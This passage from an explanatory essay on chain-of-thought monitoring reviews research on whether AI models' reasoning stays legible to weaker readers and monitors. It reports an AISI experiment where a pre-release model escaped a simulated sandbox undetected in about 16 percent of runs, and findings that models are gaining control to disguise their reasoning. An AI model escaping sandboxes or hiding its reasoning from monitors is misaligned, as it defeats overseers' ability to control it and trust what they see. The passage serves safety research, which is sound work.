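In a separate AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what they could do, while a monitor saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of all runs, so about 16 percent of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Because the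 monitor never read any reasoning, the result can't show whether the reasoning was in strange terms.

### Can a weaker reader follow?

A useful test would be to give a strong model's reasoning to a weaker reader and measure what the reader can do with it. The legibility study by Emmons and colleagues instead used a capable model as the judge.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used two small models as readers instead. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave each reader progressively longer portions of a chain, let it finish the problem after each one and recorded whether its answer was correct. Their main score is the reader's average accuracy over all the portions. For example, a reader that was right 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time after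 a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the text would score 50 percent.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, came eleventh on this score. Across all the models, higher accuracy tended to go with slightly less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), and text length explained little of this. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the four most accurate models, ranked first and third. Their text was long and repetitive, which seems to have helped the small models. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that the best models rank lowest.

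Omitted steps explain this result better than a vocabulary gap does. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, and a reader that can't fill in a missing step will fail even if it knows every concept in the text. Roytburg and colleagues also found that the score helped predict whether weak monitors could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, but was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts. The leading companies provide only summaries of their closed models' reasoning, so the study had to leave those models out. Outsiders therefore can't run this test on the models where a vocabulary gap would matter most.

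*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, tests whether a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, and one that always raises an alarm scores zero. The paper reports that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. These are good signs for the models of the time, but the main monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, which may understand a related model's habits better than a person would.

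Studies with human readers are rarer. Roytburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhambri and colleagues that asked people whether reasoning text was interpretable. A reader's opinion is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, since text can seem clear and still mislead.

### What a vocabulary gap would look like

Experimenters could look for a vocabulary gap by comparing how well different readers do the same task. In an invented example, each reader predicts which of two actions a model will take, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

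| Reader | Reason isn't in the text | Private shorthand | New but teachable concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model, prompt only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of the model, prompt and reasoning | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Person, prompt and reasoning | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Person with a glossary as well | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Person after lessons with examples | 50% | 90% | 85% |

The copy of the model shows whether the text contains information that helps predict the model's behavior. The copy must also make a prediction from the prompt alone, because it might know what it would do without reading the reasoning. A glossary then separates familiar concepts with new names from concepts that people have to learn, as the grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero's puzzles. If people still don't understand a concept after being taught it, the concept might be untranslatable, or the lessons might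 be bad.

Researchers could also test single words by replacing "watchers" with "graders" throughout the reasoning and letting the model continue. If its actions stayed the same on average, the ordinary word would preserve whatever part of the meaning affected them. Some of o3's words might have no effect on its actions, like a verbal tic.

On present evidence, "watchers" is private shorthand for a concept people already have. People worked out that it often meant whoever might be checking. "Redwood" covers a looser group of things, but "anything that resembles a safety test" describes most of them. The larger difficulty is that these meanings keep changing. A glossary written for one version of a model could be wrong for the next, so someone would have to keep rewriting it. In the meantime, the monitor could miss dangerous reasoning even though people have all the concepts they need to understand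 it.

### Fragile or failing

Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that readable reasoning might not last. They recommended using it alongside other safety methods, and asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported some encouraging evidence that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and suggested that they might be equally bad at disguising it. Models had even less control after more post-training and when they reasoned for longer.

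By November OpenAI was less hopeful. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their reasoning, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

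Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's technical report, had described oversight earlier in the year as "pretty decent" and "Not great, not terrible". An AISI report from May, based partly on interviews with experts, warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless people acted. It recommended measuring the decline, trying to preserve what works and developing fallback methods. In December AISI still considered monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

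Others expect the method to fail soon. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* says that within a year it will very probably be unable to do what it does now. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that AI systems' thoughts would become less legible. So far, though, legibility has fallen mainly because models write less. For the lightning analogy to apply, they would have to write in terms people can't understand.

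Both sides mostly agree on the direction of change but disagree about how much developers can do about it. A company can avoid penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, limit looping, or pay for models to write at greater length. The link with perplexity is harder to avoid, because a model's initial training is meant to make it better at predicting text, and better prediction improves nearly everything else the model does. To keep its models' reasoning in writing, a company would have to give up some of that improvement while its competitors did not.
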